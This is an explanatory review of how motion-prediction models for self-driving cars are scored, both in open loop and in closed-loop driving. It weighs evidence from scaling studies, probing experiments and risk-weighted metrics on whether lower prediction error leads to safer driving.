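# Does more accurate motion prediction make a self-driving car drive better? Judging prediction models inside the full driving system

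## How a self-driving car uses predictions, and how predictions and driving are scored

Motion prediction is the part of a self-driving car's software that forecasts where nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will go, usually over the next three to eight seconds. The car needs these forecasts because it cannot stop or swerve instantly. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), it travels 30 metres in two seconds, and in that time a car waiting in a driveway may pull into its lane.

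Many self-driving cars run on a driving stack, a chain of four software modules. Perception uses camera, lidar and radar data to locate the objects around the car. The predictor forecasts the paths of other road users. The planner chooses a path for the car itself, called the ego vehicle, and the controller turns that path into steering, throttle and braking. Some developers instead train a single network to do the whole job. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) notes that modular stacks remain popular because engineers can interpret them, check their safety and develop them more easily.

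Predictors have been studied extensively on their own, apart from the rest of the driving system. Companies publish large datasets of recorded traffic, research teams train predictors on them, and public leaderboards rank the predictors by the distance between predicted and recorded paths. A higher-ranked predictor does not necessarily make a car drive better, and testing whether it does requires separate measures of prediction and driving.

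### One moment of driving

Suppose a self-driving car is driving at 15 m/s and another car is creeping out of a driveway 40 metres ahead. The perception system puts a box around each object and records the object's position, heading and speed. The predictor combines the recent history of those boxes with a map and the state of the traffic lights. Bouzidi and colleagues give their predictor one second of past motion, sampled ten times a second, and the map within 100 metres, and it predicts motion over the next six seconds.

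A predictor usually outputs several modes, which are alternative futures, each with a probability. For the creeping car, these might be "pulls out and joins the lane" at 0.6, "stops at the kerb" at 0.3 and "crosses to the far lane" at 0.1. Within each mode, many predictors give a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over positions at each time step, so the forecast includes a spread around the expected position.

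The planner then solves an optimisation problem. In the general form that Bouzidi and colleagues write down, it looks for the sequence of states $z_k$ (position, heading, speed) and control inputs $u_k$ (acceleration, steering) with the lowest total cost:

$$\min_{z,u}\ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} J_k(z_k,u_k) + J_N(z_N) \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_{k+1}=f(z_k,u_k),\ \ z_k\in\mathcal{Z},\ \ u_k\in\mathcal{U}$$

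Here $J$ is the cost, $f$ is a model of how the vehicle moves, and $\mathcal{Z}$ and $\mathcal{U}$ are the allowed states and inputs. One planner in the study has a cost that rewards progress along the route and penalises sideways deviation, high jerk and fast steering. Predictions mostly affect the plan through $\mathcal{Z}$, because the planner rules out any state that would put the ego vehicle where another road user is predicted to be at the same time. If the plan assumes that the creeping car stops, the lowest-cost path is to carry on, but if it has to allow for the car pulling out, that path may involve braking or moving over.

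The controller follows the chosen path for a fraction of a second, typically a tenth, and then the whole chain runs again on a new scene. That new scene depends in part on the old prediction. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, write the step from one scene to the next as a product:

$$T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)=T_1(s^{ego}_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\;T_2(s^{exo}_{t+1}\mid s_t)$$

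The scene is $s_t$, the predictions are $a_t$, and "exo" marks everyone except the ego vehicle. The predictions appear only in $T_1$, where they affect how the ego vehicle moves. Its new position is part of the next scene, which the other drivers react to. If the ego vehicle slows down, for example, the driver in the driveway may take it as an invitation to pull out. In a recording, the predictions can't affect the other drivers, because the recorded car moves the same way whatever the predictor outputs. Tran and colleagues call the resulting difference between recorded and actual traffic the dynamics gap.

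A crash in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025 shows how a wrong prediction can lead to a collision. An unoccupied robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, slowed and steered right because it expected a passenger car to keep moving forward, according to Claims Journal (2025). The other driver stopped to yield, and the vehicles collided, without injuries. In the recall filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox describes an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a car edging out of a driveway would continue into the lane. The robotaxi could plan around that prediction and then be unable to respond in time. Zoox found in simulation and analysis that the fault would arise only above 40 mph, presumably because a slower car still has room to brake, and it recalled the software on 270 vehicles. An earlier Waymo filing, NHTSA's *Part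 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, concerns a rarer case in which the software may have wrongly predicted the motion of a vehicle being towed at a persistent angle.

### Scoring the forecast

With recorded traffic, a researcher can check a forecast at once, since the file already holds what the road user did next. Let $(x_t,y_t)$ be the true position at time step $t$, $(\hat{x}_t,\hat{y}_t)$ the predicted one, and $T$ the number of steps. The distance between the two positions, and the average and final displacement errors, are

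$$d_t=\sqrt{(x_t-\hat{x}_t)^2+(y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2},\qquad \text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t,\qquad \text{FDE}=d_T$$

Suppose a car's true positions, in metres, are (10,0), (20,0) and (30,0), and the forecast is (10,0), (20,1) and (30,3). The forecast gets the forward distance right but drifts sideways. The errors are 0, 1 and 3 metres, so the ADE is (0 + 1 + 3)/3, or about 1.33 m, and the FDE is 3 m, which is most of the width of a lane.

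For a predictor with $K$ modes, benchmarks usually take the best one:

$$\text{minADE}_K=\min_{k}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t^{\,k},\qquad \text{minFDE}_K=\min_{k} d_T^{\,k}$$

If the predictor in the example adds a second mode that is off by 0.5 m at every step, the minADE falls from 1.33 m to 0.5 m and the minFDE from 3 m to 0.5 m, although the first mode is as wrong as before. Neither score depends on the probabilities the predictor gives the modes. If it gave 95% to the bad mode and 5% to the good one, the minADE would still be 0.5 m, but a planner that used only the most probable mode would plan around the wrong path for the other car.

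The number of modes, or paths a predictor may offer, considerably affects its score. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues let one predictor offer between 1 and 24 paths in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, the paper that introduced Waymo's motion dataset. Its minADE improved as the number rose. Its score on a stricter measure, which penalises confident but wrong paths, was best with three paths for forecasts of three and five seconds and with six for eight seconds. The number of paths also affects comparisons with simple baselines. In their tests of eight-second forecasts for vehicles, the best learned model had an error of 1.34 m, against 11.0 m for a constant-velocity predictor, which assumes that every road user keeps its present speed and heading, but the learned model was allowed six paths and the baseline only one.

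The miss rate is the share of cases in which no mode comes close enough to the true path. Ettinger and colleagues allow less error across the direction of travel than along it, because a forecast in the wrong lane is worse than one slightly ahead or behind. The limits are 1 m across and 2 m along at three seconds, and 3 m and 6 m at eight seconds. For slow road users, they shrink to as little as half. If the steps in the example are one second apart, the first mode alone would be a miss.

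Negative log-likelihood, or NLL, brings in the width of the forecast. If $p_t$ is the probability density that the forecast assigns to positions at step $t$, then

$$\text{NLL}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(x_t,y_t)$$

and lower is better. For a circular Gaussian with spread $\sigma$, each step contributes $\log(2\pi\sigma^2)+d_t^2/(2\sigma^2)$. A forecast that is off by 1 m with a spread of 1 m contributes 2.34. One that is equally far off with a spread of only 0.2 m contributes 11.12. The two have the same displacement error, and the higher figure is the price of misplaced confidence, the kind of fault that Zoox reported. Bouzidi and colleagues use a version called minNLL, which takes the best of the $K$ modes.

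Prediction competitions score one forecast per road user in each scene, made at a single moment, but a predictor in a moving car makes new forecasts many times a second. The competition scores do not measure temporal consistency, which is whether successive forecasts agree with each other. Two predictors can have the same ADE even if one switches between "pulls out" and "stops" at every step.

### Scoring the drive

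A drive has no single correct path, so researchers measure its consequences. Measures with similar names can have different definitions. Bouzidi and colleagues use an at-fault collision rate, which includes only collisions that the ego vehicle should have avoided. Tran and colleagues count the share of time steps at which the ego vehicle comes within 1 metre of another road user, because one of their planners rarely has real collisions. Figures from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

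Time to collision is the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their present speed and heading. If a self-driving car is travelling at 15 m/s, 20 metres behind a car travelling at 5 m/s, the gap closes at 10 m/s and the time to collision is 2 seconds. Nearly all drives end without a crash, and this measure still captures danger in them.

The usual measures of comfort are deceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A car that goes from steady speed to braking at 4 m/s² over one second has an average jerk of 4 m/s³. If it reaches the same deceleration in half a second, the jerk is 8 m/s³, and passengers feel a jolt.

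Progress is the distance covered along the route, and travel time and average speed measure much the same thing. Calculating fuel or energy use requires a model of the engine or motor as well as the speed record, though the basic physics is simple. A 1,500 kg car that slows from 15 to 10 m/s loses about 94 kilojoules of kinetic energy. If it slowed for a car that never pulled out, it has to supply that energy again to regain its speed, less whatever a hybrid or electric drive recovers. Tran and colleagues report "efficiency", but they mean average speed, and a gain on that measure doesn't show whether the car used less fuel.

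To rank systems, researchers fold several measures into one number. Tran and colleagues rescale safety, efficiency and comfort to run from 0 to 1 and take the plain average, so a smooth ride can make up for a close call. A much-used alternative comes from nuPlan, a simulator and benchmark built at the self-driving company Motional on 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe a score in which some measures act as multipliers and the rest form a weighted average. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, write it out in full:

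$$\text{score}=\prod_{m\in M}\text{score}_m\times\frac{\sum_{w\in W}\text{weight}_w\cdot\text{score}_w}{\sum_{w\in W}\text{weight}_w}$$

The documentation of nuPlan gives the values for each scene, which lasts 15 seconds:

| Measure | Role | Value |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | multiplier | 0 with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, or with several objects; 0.5 with one object, such as a traffic cone; 1 if none |
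| Drivable area | multiplier | 0 if a corner of the car goes more than 0.3 m outside it; otherwise 1 |
| Driving direction | multiplier | 0 after more than 6 m against the traffic; 0.5 after more than 2 m; otherwise 1 |
| Making progress | multiplier | 0 below 20% of the human driver's progress; otherwise 1 |
| Time to collision | weight 5 | 1 if it stays above 0.95 s; otherwise 0 |
| Progress | weight 5 | share of the human driver's progress, at most 1 |
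| Speed limit | weight 4 | falls from 1 towards 0 with the size and duration of speeding |
| Comfort | weight 2 | 1 if acceleration, jerk and turning stay within limits; otherwise 0 |

Suppose a car covers 80% of the human driver's distance, keeps a safe time to collision, obeys the speed limit and brakes too sharply once. Its score is (4 + 5 + 4 + 0)/16, or 0.81. If it also clips a cone, the score halves to 0.41. If it is at fault for hitting a cyclist, the score is 0. A car that hardly moves also scores 0. The planner's final score is the average over all scenes.

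This score counts time to collision and comfort as pass or fail, so if a better predictor increases the time to collision from 1 second to 3, the score doesn't change. The score also doesn't include fuel use. Normal human driving falls short of a perfect 1. When Dauner and colleagues replayed recorded human drives, the drivers scored 94 out of 100 on time to collision and 97 on speed limits.

### Open loop and closed loop

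Open-loop evaluation scores a model's output against recorded data, and the output has no effect on what happens next. Prediction leaderboards use this method. In closed-loop evaluation, the output steers the car step by step, and the researcher scores the resulting drive. In nuPlan, a controller turns each planned path into commands, and a simple vehicle model (a "kinematic bicycle", with one wheel per axle) computes how the car moves in response, so the car can't jump to a position the model couldn't reach.

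Once the simulated ego vehicle moves differently from the recorded car, the simulator has to determine what other road users do. Non-reactive agents replay their recorded paths regardless. If the ego vehicle brakes where the human driver did not, the recorded car behind may run into it. The original paper, *NuPlan* (2021), cites earlier work in which this kind of artefact caused the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation. This helps explain why nuPlan's score does not penalise collisions in which another vehicle hits the ego vehicle from behind.

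Reactive agents respond. In nuPlan, the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for keeping a distance. A vehicle with speed $v$, gap $s$ to the vehicle in front and closing speed $\Delta v$ accelerates by

$$\dot{v}=a\left(1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right),\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

where $v_0$ is the desired speed, $s_0$ the gap at standstill, $T$ the time headway, $a$ and $b$ the limits on acceleration and braking, and $\delta$ an exponent. With a standstill gap of 1 m and a headway of 1.5 s, the settings that Dauner and colleagues list for a planner of this type, a vehicle at a steady 10 m/s wants 16 metres of room. These agents stick to the centre of their lane and never change their minds about where they are going. Pedestrians and cyclists still replay their recordings, because Karnchanachari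 and colleagues judged their behaviour too uncooperative to model well.

The choice of agents can change a planner's score. *CaRL* (2025) lists a learned planner that scores 90 out of 100 in replayed traffic and 83 in IDM traffic, while the rule-based PDM-Closed stays above 92 in both. PDM-Closed may be steadier partly because it builds its candidate paths from IDM. Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that a planner that shares the agents' assumptions may have an unfair advantage. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the IDM vehicles with learned ones that behave more like human drivers. Bouzidi and colleagues instead chose non-reactive agents, so that every predictor would face the same traffic. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the test is only partly closed-loop because no other driver can respond to what the ego vehicle does.

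### Forecasting the car's own path

ADE and FDE are also used to score the path a model plans for the ego vehicle. In nuPlan's open-loop challenge, the score depends on how close that path lies to the one the human driver took. The formulas are the same as for predicting other road users, but an error means something different. A forecast of the car in the driveway is wrong if the car does something else, whereas the ego vehicle chooses its own path, so a difference from the human driver's path isn't necessarily a mistake. If the human driver passed a parked van with 1 metre to spare and the model would leave 1.5 metres, the displacement error is half a metre, but the driving is no worse.

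A model can also forecast the ego path well without information about other traffic. Dauner and colleagues built a small network that uses only the centreline of the route and the car's own recent motion, and it beat all their baselines at that task. No planner could rely on such a model to avoid a collision. Karnchanachari and colleagues' conclusion that a good "motion forecasting model" does not translate into closed-loop ability therefore concerns models that output the ego path. It does not show that accurate predictions of other road users are useless to a planner.

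### The question and four positions

The top leaderboard entries now differ little in error. Bouzidi and colleagues report that the errors of the best 100 entries for Argoverse 2, a widely used dataset, differ by less than 15 cm, and those of the best 20 for Waymo's dataset by 8 cm. The question is whether a predictor with a lower error makes a car safer, smoother and more fuel-efficient.

One position is that accuracy is a good guide to driving performance, because a planner can make better plans with more accurate forecasts. Another is that errors should be weighted by how much they change the self-driving car's plan, so a metre of error in the forecast for a vehicle about to cross the car's path counts more than the same error for one driving away. Advocates of closed-loop testing argue that a predictor must be tested while the car drives using its forecasts, because the forecasts can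 influence the surrounding traffic only in such a test. A fourth position is that the criteria should depend on the intended application, including how far ahead the predictor must forecast, how fast it must run and which mistakes the car can tolerate.

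## The case that more accurate prediction brings better driving

If a car creeping at the kerb is about to pull out and no forecast includes that move, the planner has no basis for slowing down, however good its optimisation is. If the car is going to stay at the kerb, a forecast that correctly predicts this prevents an unnecessary stop. Both planners that Bouzidi and colleagues tested reached their highest overall scores with an oracle predictor, which gives the planner the recorded future movements of other road users.

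Offline tests are also quick to run. Scoring a predictor on a recorded scene takes one forecast per road user, and a computer can process thousands of scenes in parallel. A 15-second closed-loop simulation at ten steps a second takes 150 rounds of prediction and planning, which have to run in order because each round starts from the scene the last one produced. An offline test also gives every team the same score for the same forecasts, whatever planner the team uses, which makes a public competition possible.

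Predictors developed quickly under this system. *DriveGPT* (Huang, Wolff and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier published models ranging from 72,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) for VectorNet to 523 million for GUMP. MTR, one of the predictors Bouzidi and colleagues tested, has about 66 million. Bouzidi and colleagues write that reported accuracy is now far beyond what people can typically manage.

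In 2025, only 8 cm separated the top 20 on Waymo's leaderboard, which is the distance a car at 15 m/s covers in about 5 milliseconds. A planner could probably do little with 8 cm if the gain were spread evenly over all forecasts. But the ranking uses averages, so it does not distinguish an even gain from one where a single forecast in a hundred is 8 metres better, for example because the predictor correctly expected a turn. An improvement like that could prevent a crash.

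### Waymo's scaling study

The best evidence for this position comes from Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked whether forecasts improve in a regular way as training uses more computing power, and whether the resulting models also drive better.

They used nearly half a million hours of driving by human safety drivers, which they cut into 541 million overlapping training examples. Each example gives the model five seconds of the past and asks for the next eleven seconds of motion for eight road users, who can include the ego vehicle. The model works much like a language model. It divides motion into small steps from a fixed vocabulary, called motion tokens, and predicts them one after another:

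$$p(A_1,\dots,A_T\mid S)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{m=1}^{8}p(a_t^m\mid A_{<t},S)$$

Here $S$ is the scene, $a_t^m$ is the move of road user $m$ at step $t$, and $A_{<t}$ stands for everyone's earlier moves. Each move depends on what the others have just done, so the model can predict that one car will brake because another pulls out. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the moves people actually made. Like NLL, this loss penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong.

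Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with 0.9 to 118 million parameters, at seven compute budgets that span more than two orders of magnitude. With a fixed budget, a larger model can process fewer examples, so some size in between gives the lowest loss. For each budget, they fitted a parabola to the losses and took its lowest point. The best model size $N$ and number of examples $D$ grew with compute $C$ as

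$$N_{opt}\propto C^{\,0.63\pm0.08},\qquad D_{opt}\propto C^{\,0.44\pm0.06}$$

With ten times the compute, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. These models are about one-fiftieth the size of the best language models for the same compute, which matters because they have to run on a computer that fits in a car.

The loss of the best model fell steadily with compute, along the curve

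$$L(C)=aC^{b}+L_\infty$$

where $b$ is negative and $L_\infty$ is a floor that more compute does not lower. The floor may reflect real unpredictability in traffic. It may also come from the overlap between training examples or from the limited description of the scene that the models received.

The minADE also fell as compute increased. The researchers sampled 64 futures from each model, grouped them into 12 and measured the error of the closest. They also used a weighted ADE, in which each path's error counts in proportion to its probability. The earlier example of a predictor that gave 95% to its worse path had a minADE of 0.5 m, but its weighted ADE is 1.29 m. The weighted ADE fell with compute too, so the larger models did not improve merely by spreading their guesses widely enough for one to be close to the actual path. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their compute budgets cover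 too small a range to establish a power law for these distances.

### From forecasting to driving

To make the prediction models drive, the researchers briefly trained each one to output a path for the ego vehicle alone, given a rough route to its destination. This extra training used $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations for every model. Even the smallest model had used about a thousand times as many in its main training, so most of each model's ability came from learning to forecast traffic.

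Each simulated drive lasts 30 seconds at ten steps a second. Some of the other road users replay their recordings, and others are learned agents that can respond to the ego vehicle. At every step, the model samples $R=128$ paths for the ego vehicle, and the following rule picks one of them:

$$y^*=\arg\min_{y_i}\ \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j}\text{ADE}(y_i,y_j)-\alpha\Big(\text{Progress}(y_i)-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{j}\text{Progress}(y_j)\Big)$$

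ADE here is the distance between two sampled paths. The first term is low for a path that lies close to the rest. The second favours paths that get further along the route than average, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly. The car follows the chosen path for a tenth of a second, and then the model samples again.

Suppose the model samples only three paths. Path A covers 62 metres, path B covers 60, and path C brakes and covers 45. The ADE is 1 m between A and B, 5 m between B and C, and 6 m between A and C. With $\alpha=0$, the scores are 2.33 for A, 2.00 for B and 3.67 for C, and the car takes B, the path in the middle. With $\alpha=0.2$, the scores become 1.07, 1.13 and 5.80, and the car takes A. The rule has no term for collisions, so the car avoids other road users only to the extent that the sampled paths do. Those paths tend to avoid them because the model learned from people who did.

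Some models might get further than others only because they drive more boldly. To control for this, Baniodeh and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ separately for each model. They aimed for a similar ratio, across all models, of scenes in which the car got much further than the human driver to scenes in which it got much less far. They seem to have tuned and tested on the same scenes, but this probably made little difference because they adjusted only one number per model.

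A drive counts as a failure if the ego vehicle causes a collision or travels significantly more or less far than the human driver did. The number of failures fell as compute grew, along a curve of the same shape as the loss curve. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance "can serve as a good proxy for closed loop". Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) makes the bolder claim that the result suggests "real-world AV performance can be improved by increasing training data and compute", although the drives were all simulated.

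### The argument from confounded comparisons

Many earlier studies found little connection between open-loop and closed-loop scores. Baniodeh and colleagues cite seven of them, including those by Bouzidi and colleagues and by Dauner and colleagues, and argue that the comparisons were confounded because the models differed in architecture, size and training objective at once. Each of these can affect driving in ways that displacement error doesn't measure. For example, a predictor trained only on its best mode may have a lower minADE but less reliable probabilities than one trained on all its modes. If the second predictor drives better, that would not show that accuracy is useless. Waymo's study kept the design and objective fixed and changed only the scale.

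The objection applies to newer work too. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no significant correlation between displacement error and driving score, but it compared eight different methods.

In one part of their study, Bouzidi and colleagues compared predictors with smaller versions of the same design. MTR has 65 million parameters and its small version has 9 million. On the datasets they had trained on, the large one had a minADE of 0.60 m and the small one 0.64 m, yet the small one drove at least as well. This is only weak evidence against the claim that more accurate prediction brings better driving. On nuPlan's data, which neither had trained on, both had an error of 0.64 m, so there was little extra accuracy for a planner to use. The driving test also had only 50 scenes, so a few more or fewer collisions could change the order.

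Waymo's design has a different confounder, compute. A model trained with more compute has a lower minADE, but it probably also gives better probabilities and has learned more about rare situations, and any of these could reduce failures. The study shows that scaling up improves both forecasts and driving, but not that lowering minADE in some other way, such as by choosing the six paths more cleverly, will make a car drive better. Leaderboard entries lower their errors in many ways, and 8 cm is a small difference compared with what a hundredfold increase in compute can bring.

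The result also comes from a system unlike the driving stack, because Waymo's network drove the car itself instead of passing forecasts to a separate planner. After the extra training, it output only the ego path, so the test did not measure whether accurate forecasts of other road users help a planner. In a side experiment closer to that question, Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on other road users and then had them forecast the ego vehicle, which the models did reasonably well. Ten miles of observing others were as useful as two to three miles of the ego vehicle's own recorded driving. Learning to predict others evidently teaches a model something about driving, although the researchers measured this by the loss and did not run those models in closed loop.

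The study's definition of failure makes a link between forecasting and driving easier to find. Two of the three kinds of failure are departures from the human driver's progress, and a model that forecasts human driving more accurately will depart from it less. A car that waits behind a double-parked van that the human driver overtook may be counted as failing even though it did nothing dangerous. The study reports the three kinds as one total, so it doesn't show whether collisions fell as much as failures overall. It also doesn't measure jerk or fuel use.

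### Scaling tests at other companies

If confounding were the whole explanation, other studies of a single model family should find the same link that Waymo found. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA trained one simple network to turn camera images into a path for the ego vehicle, using ten datasets from 16 to 8,192 hours. The open-loop error kept falling as the data grew. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours lowered the FDE from 0.936 to 0.912 m, and they estimated that a further 5% reduction would take another 273,000 hours.

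The driving stopped improving much earlier. Naumann and colleagues tested the models in a detailed simulator, using two motorway scenarios with little traffic, and measured how far the car drove before it left the drivable area. This distance grew with more training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at about 1 km. They also tried altering the training images to narrow the gap with the simulator and enlarging part of the network, but neither helped.

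Their main explanation is covariate shift, where the car meets situations its training data did not contain. A small steering error moves the car off the centre of the lane. The view from there is rare in recordings of good drivers, so the next error is likely to be larger. An open-loop test never shows this, because every forecast starts from where the human driver was.

This counterexample has the controls that Baniodeh and colleagues ask for, so confounding does not explain it. But it concerns lane keeping on nearly empty roads and does not directly test forecasts of other traffic. Waymo's models may also have had advantages in closed loop. They received object positions instead of camera images, so simulated scenes looked more like their training data. Baniodeh and colleagues also suspect that coarse motion tokens keep small errors from building up.

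Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found a more mixed pattern with data from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. They trained one design on 10,000 to 4 million recorded demonstrations. In open loop, the ADE followed a power law with an exponent of −0.188, so each doubling of the data cut the error by about 12%. They then ran the models in 100 scenes reconstructed from real recordings and scored them on five aspects of driving.

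Efficiency and navigation improved steadily with more data. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, then more slowly after somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues suggest that once the path errors are small, reducing them further rarely affects safety in most scenes. Baniodeh and colleagues cite an early version of Zheng and colleagues' paper as showing a power law in both open-loop and closed-loop tests, but the current version reports one only in open loop. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that their open-loop and closed-loop tests did not fully match, which makes the two curves harder to compare.

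They had more success choosing the training data. They doubled the number of training examples for two kinds of scene that the model handled badly, while keeping the total constant, and the path error fell by 10 to 17%. A predictor can improve a lot in such scenes while its average error over all driving hardly changes.

Two other studies give more support to the view that accurate prediction improves driving. In one, Huang and colleagues trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on 120 million driving segments and also found that the loss fell steadily with more data. They then put a model on the road, where it changed lanes in heavy traffic and yielded to an oncoming cyclist. They present these drives as examples and do not report a count of failures at each scale.

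Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, report that designs that excel in open-loop tests often fail to produce robust driving as the training data grows. Their lightweight network, BevAD, improved strongly with more data and succeeded in 72.7% of the drives in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. This fits Baniodeh and colleagues' suggestion that their forecasting gains carried over to driving partly because their architecture was simple. But NVIDIA's network was also simple, so a simple architecture can't be enough on its own.

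### Correcting a forecast inside the network

Scaling studies show whether forecasts and driving improve together, but testing whether one causes the other requires changing the forecast and seeing how the plan changes. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, did this with three driving and traffic models trained on Waymo's public dataset. One learned by imitating human drivers and another by trial and error in simulation. The third, SMART, predicts the paths of several vehicles together. None has a separate predictor, so they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that extract a forecast from a network's internal activity. Each probe predicts which of 64 squares around the ego vehicle another vehicle will occupy one to four seconds later.

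The first two models drove better in closed loop as their training data grew, much as Waymo had found. The imitation model's internal forecasts stopped improving at around 10,000 scenes, but its driving kept improving until around 20,000.

Jeon and colleagues then altered the forecasts directly, moving another vehicle's predicted position into the ego vehicle's path in some scenes and replacing a wrong forecast with the correct one in others. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error model and 40 of 64 for SMART, which is direct evidence that forecasts affect plans. Correcting a wrong forecast often led to a safer plan, but only 34 of the 181 cases were corrections. The researchers read the new plans out with probes and did not drive them. In some scenes, the plan was sound even though the forecast was wrong, so precise predictions are not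 always necessary.

The collision analysis shows that a model can do well on average and still have a dangerous weakness. In the imitation model, the vehicle about to hit the ego vehicle stood out clearly in the internal forecasts only during the last second, too late to avoid it. The trial-and-error model showed a similar pattern, though based on far fewer collisions. More training data had helped the networks ignore distant vehicles, but they still did not reliably pick out nearby vehicles that were closing in.

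Waymo's own result has not led it to abandon closed-loop testing. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) still credits scaling laws for part of the company's progress, but calls replaying recorded data "insufficient" because the surrounding traffic does not react to what the car does. It describes large-scale simulation with reactive traffic as critical.

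## The case for weighing prediction errors by their effect on the car's plan

The average prediction error over all road users can hide a bad forecast for the one vehicle about to hit the self-driving car, as it did in the networks that Jeon and colleagues examined. One remedy is to keep testing on recorded traffic but weight each error by how much it changes the car's plan, or by how much harm that change would do.

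Two wrong forecasts for a pedestrian walking along the kerb can have the same displacement error, say 2 metres, but different consequences. If a predictor forecasts a step into the road and the pedestrian stays on the pavement, the car brakes unnecessarily. If it forecasts that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement and the pedestrian steps out, the car may hit them.

How much harm the second error does depends on speed. Ramesh, Azer and Flohr (2025), in *HABIT*, use a formula from a US government study for the probability that a pedestrian hit at $v$ metres per second suffers a serious injury:

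$$P(v)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(3.164-0.288\,v)}$$

At 5 m/s the probability is 15%, and at 15 m/s it is 76%. A needless stop causes a jolt and wastes some time and energy.

HABIT is a simulated driving test in which the pedestrians copy the recorded movements of real people. Ramesh and colleagues used it to test InterFuser, a driving system that predicts pedestrians' paths and brakes if it expects a collision. In scenes where every pedestrian stood idle, the ADE was 1.84. InterFuser had 0.16 collisions per kilometre, and in 64% of the cases where it braked, nobody was crossing. In scenes where pedestrians crossed from the left, it tended to predict that they would walk the other way. The ADE was only 19% higher, at 2.19, but InterFuser had about 50 times as many collisions, at 8.35 per kilometre, and only 9% of its braking was needless. Part of that difference comes from the scenes, since a car is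 more likely to hit people who cross than people who stand still. Even so, it would be almost impossible to tell from the ADE that the system was too cautious in one set of scenes and dangerous in the other.

### Separate scores for safety and comfort

In *Beelines*, Shridhar, Ma and colleagues (2020) at Uber's self-driving unit proposed a separate score for each kind of error. They treat a forecast as the set of places that a road user will occupy. Recall is the share of the occupied space that the forecast covered, and precision is the share of the forecast space that the road user occupied. If a forecast covers 20 grid squares and a pedestrian passes through 10, 5 of them in the forecast, recall is 50% and precision is 25%. Low recall is a safety problem, and low precision makes the car brake unnecessarily.

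Shridhar and colleagues count only the space that the self-driving car could reach, because plain recall would count a pedestrian behind the car as heavily as one in front of it. They lay out a fixed set of possible manoeuvres, the "beelines" of their paper's title, which follow the road with a constant acceleration and a constant angle to the lane. Each manoeuvre is a series of footprints, each the patch of road that the car's body would cover at one moment.

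Let $p_t$ be the predicted probability that something occupies footprint $t$, and $o_t$ the true one, which is 0 or 1 if the recording leaves no doubt. Two products then describe what the car would meet on the way:

$$U_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-p_s),\qquad E_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t-1}(1-o_s)$$

$U_t$ is the probability that footprint $t$ is unprotected, meaning that no prediction would have made the car stop by then. $E_t$ is the probability that it is exposed, meaning that no real object would have stopped the car earlier. With $r_t$ for the probability that the car gets to footprint $t$, the risk score $P(\lambda)$ and the comfort score $P(\zeta)$ are

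$$P(\lambda)=\frac{\sum r_t\,U_t\,o_t\,E_t}{\sum r_t\,E_t},\qquad P(\zeta)=\frac{\sum r_t\,(1-U_t)(1-o_t)\,E_t}{\sum r_t\,(1-o_t)\,E_t}$$

where the sums run over all manoeuvres and moments. The first is the share of exposed space that holds a real object without any prediction to protect it. The second is the share of free space that predictions block for no reason. Lower is better for both.

Shridhar and colleagues work through a single manoeuvre with three equally likely footprints. Suppose a parked car is actually in the third. In one case, the model predicts a pedestrian in the second footprint, but none appears. In the other, a pedestrian is there and the model fails to predict it.

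| Case | $U_1,U_2,U_3$ | $o_1,o_2,o_3$ | $E_1,E_2,E_3$ | Risk | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0/3 = 0 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Missed pedestrian | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0/1 = 0 |

In the false alarm, the car stops for the imaginary pedestrian and never reaches the parked car, so the risk is 0, but the car loses one of the two footprints it could have used. With the missed pedestrian, one of the two footprints the car can reach involves a collision. The risk score isn't enough on its own, because a predictor that always expected an obstacle just ahead of the car would get a perfect 0, though it would have a poor comfort score.

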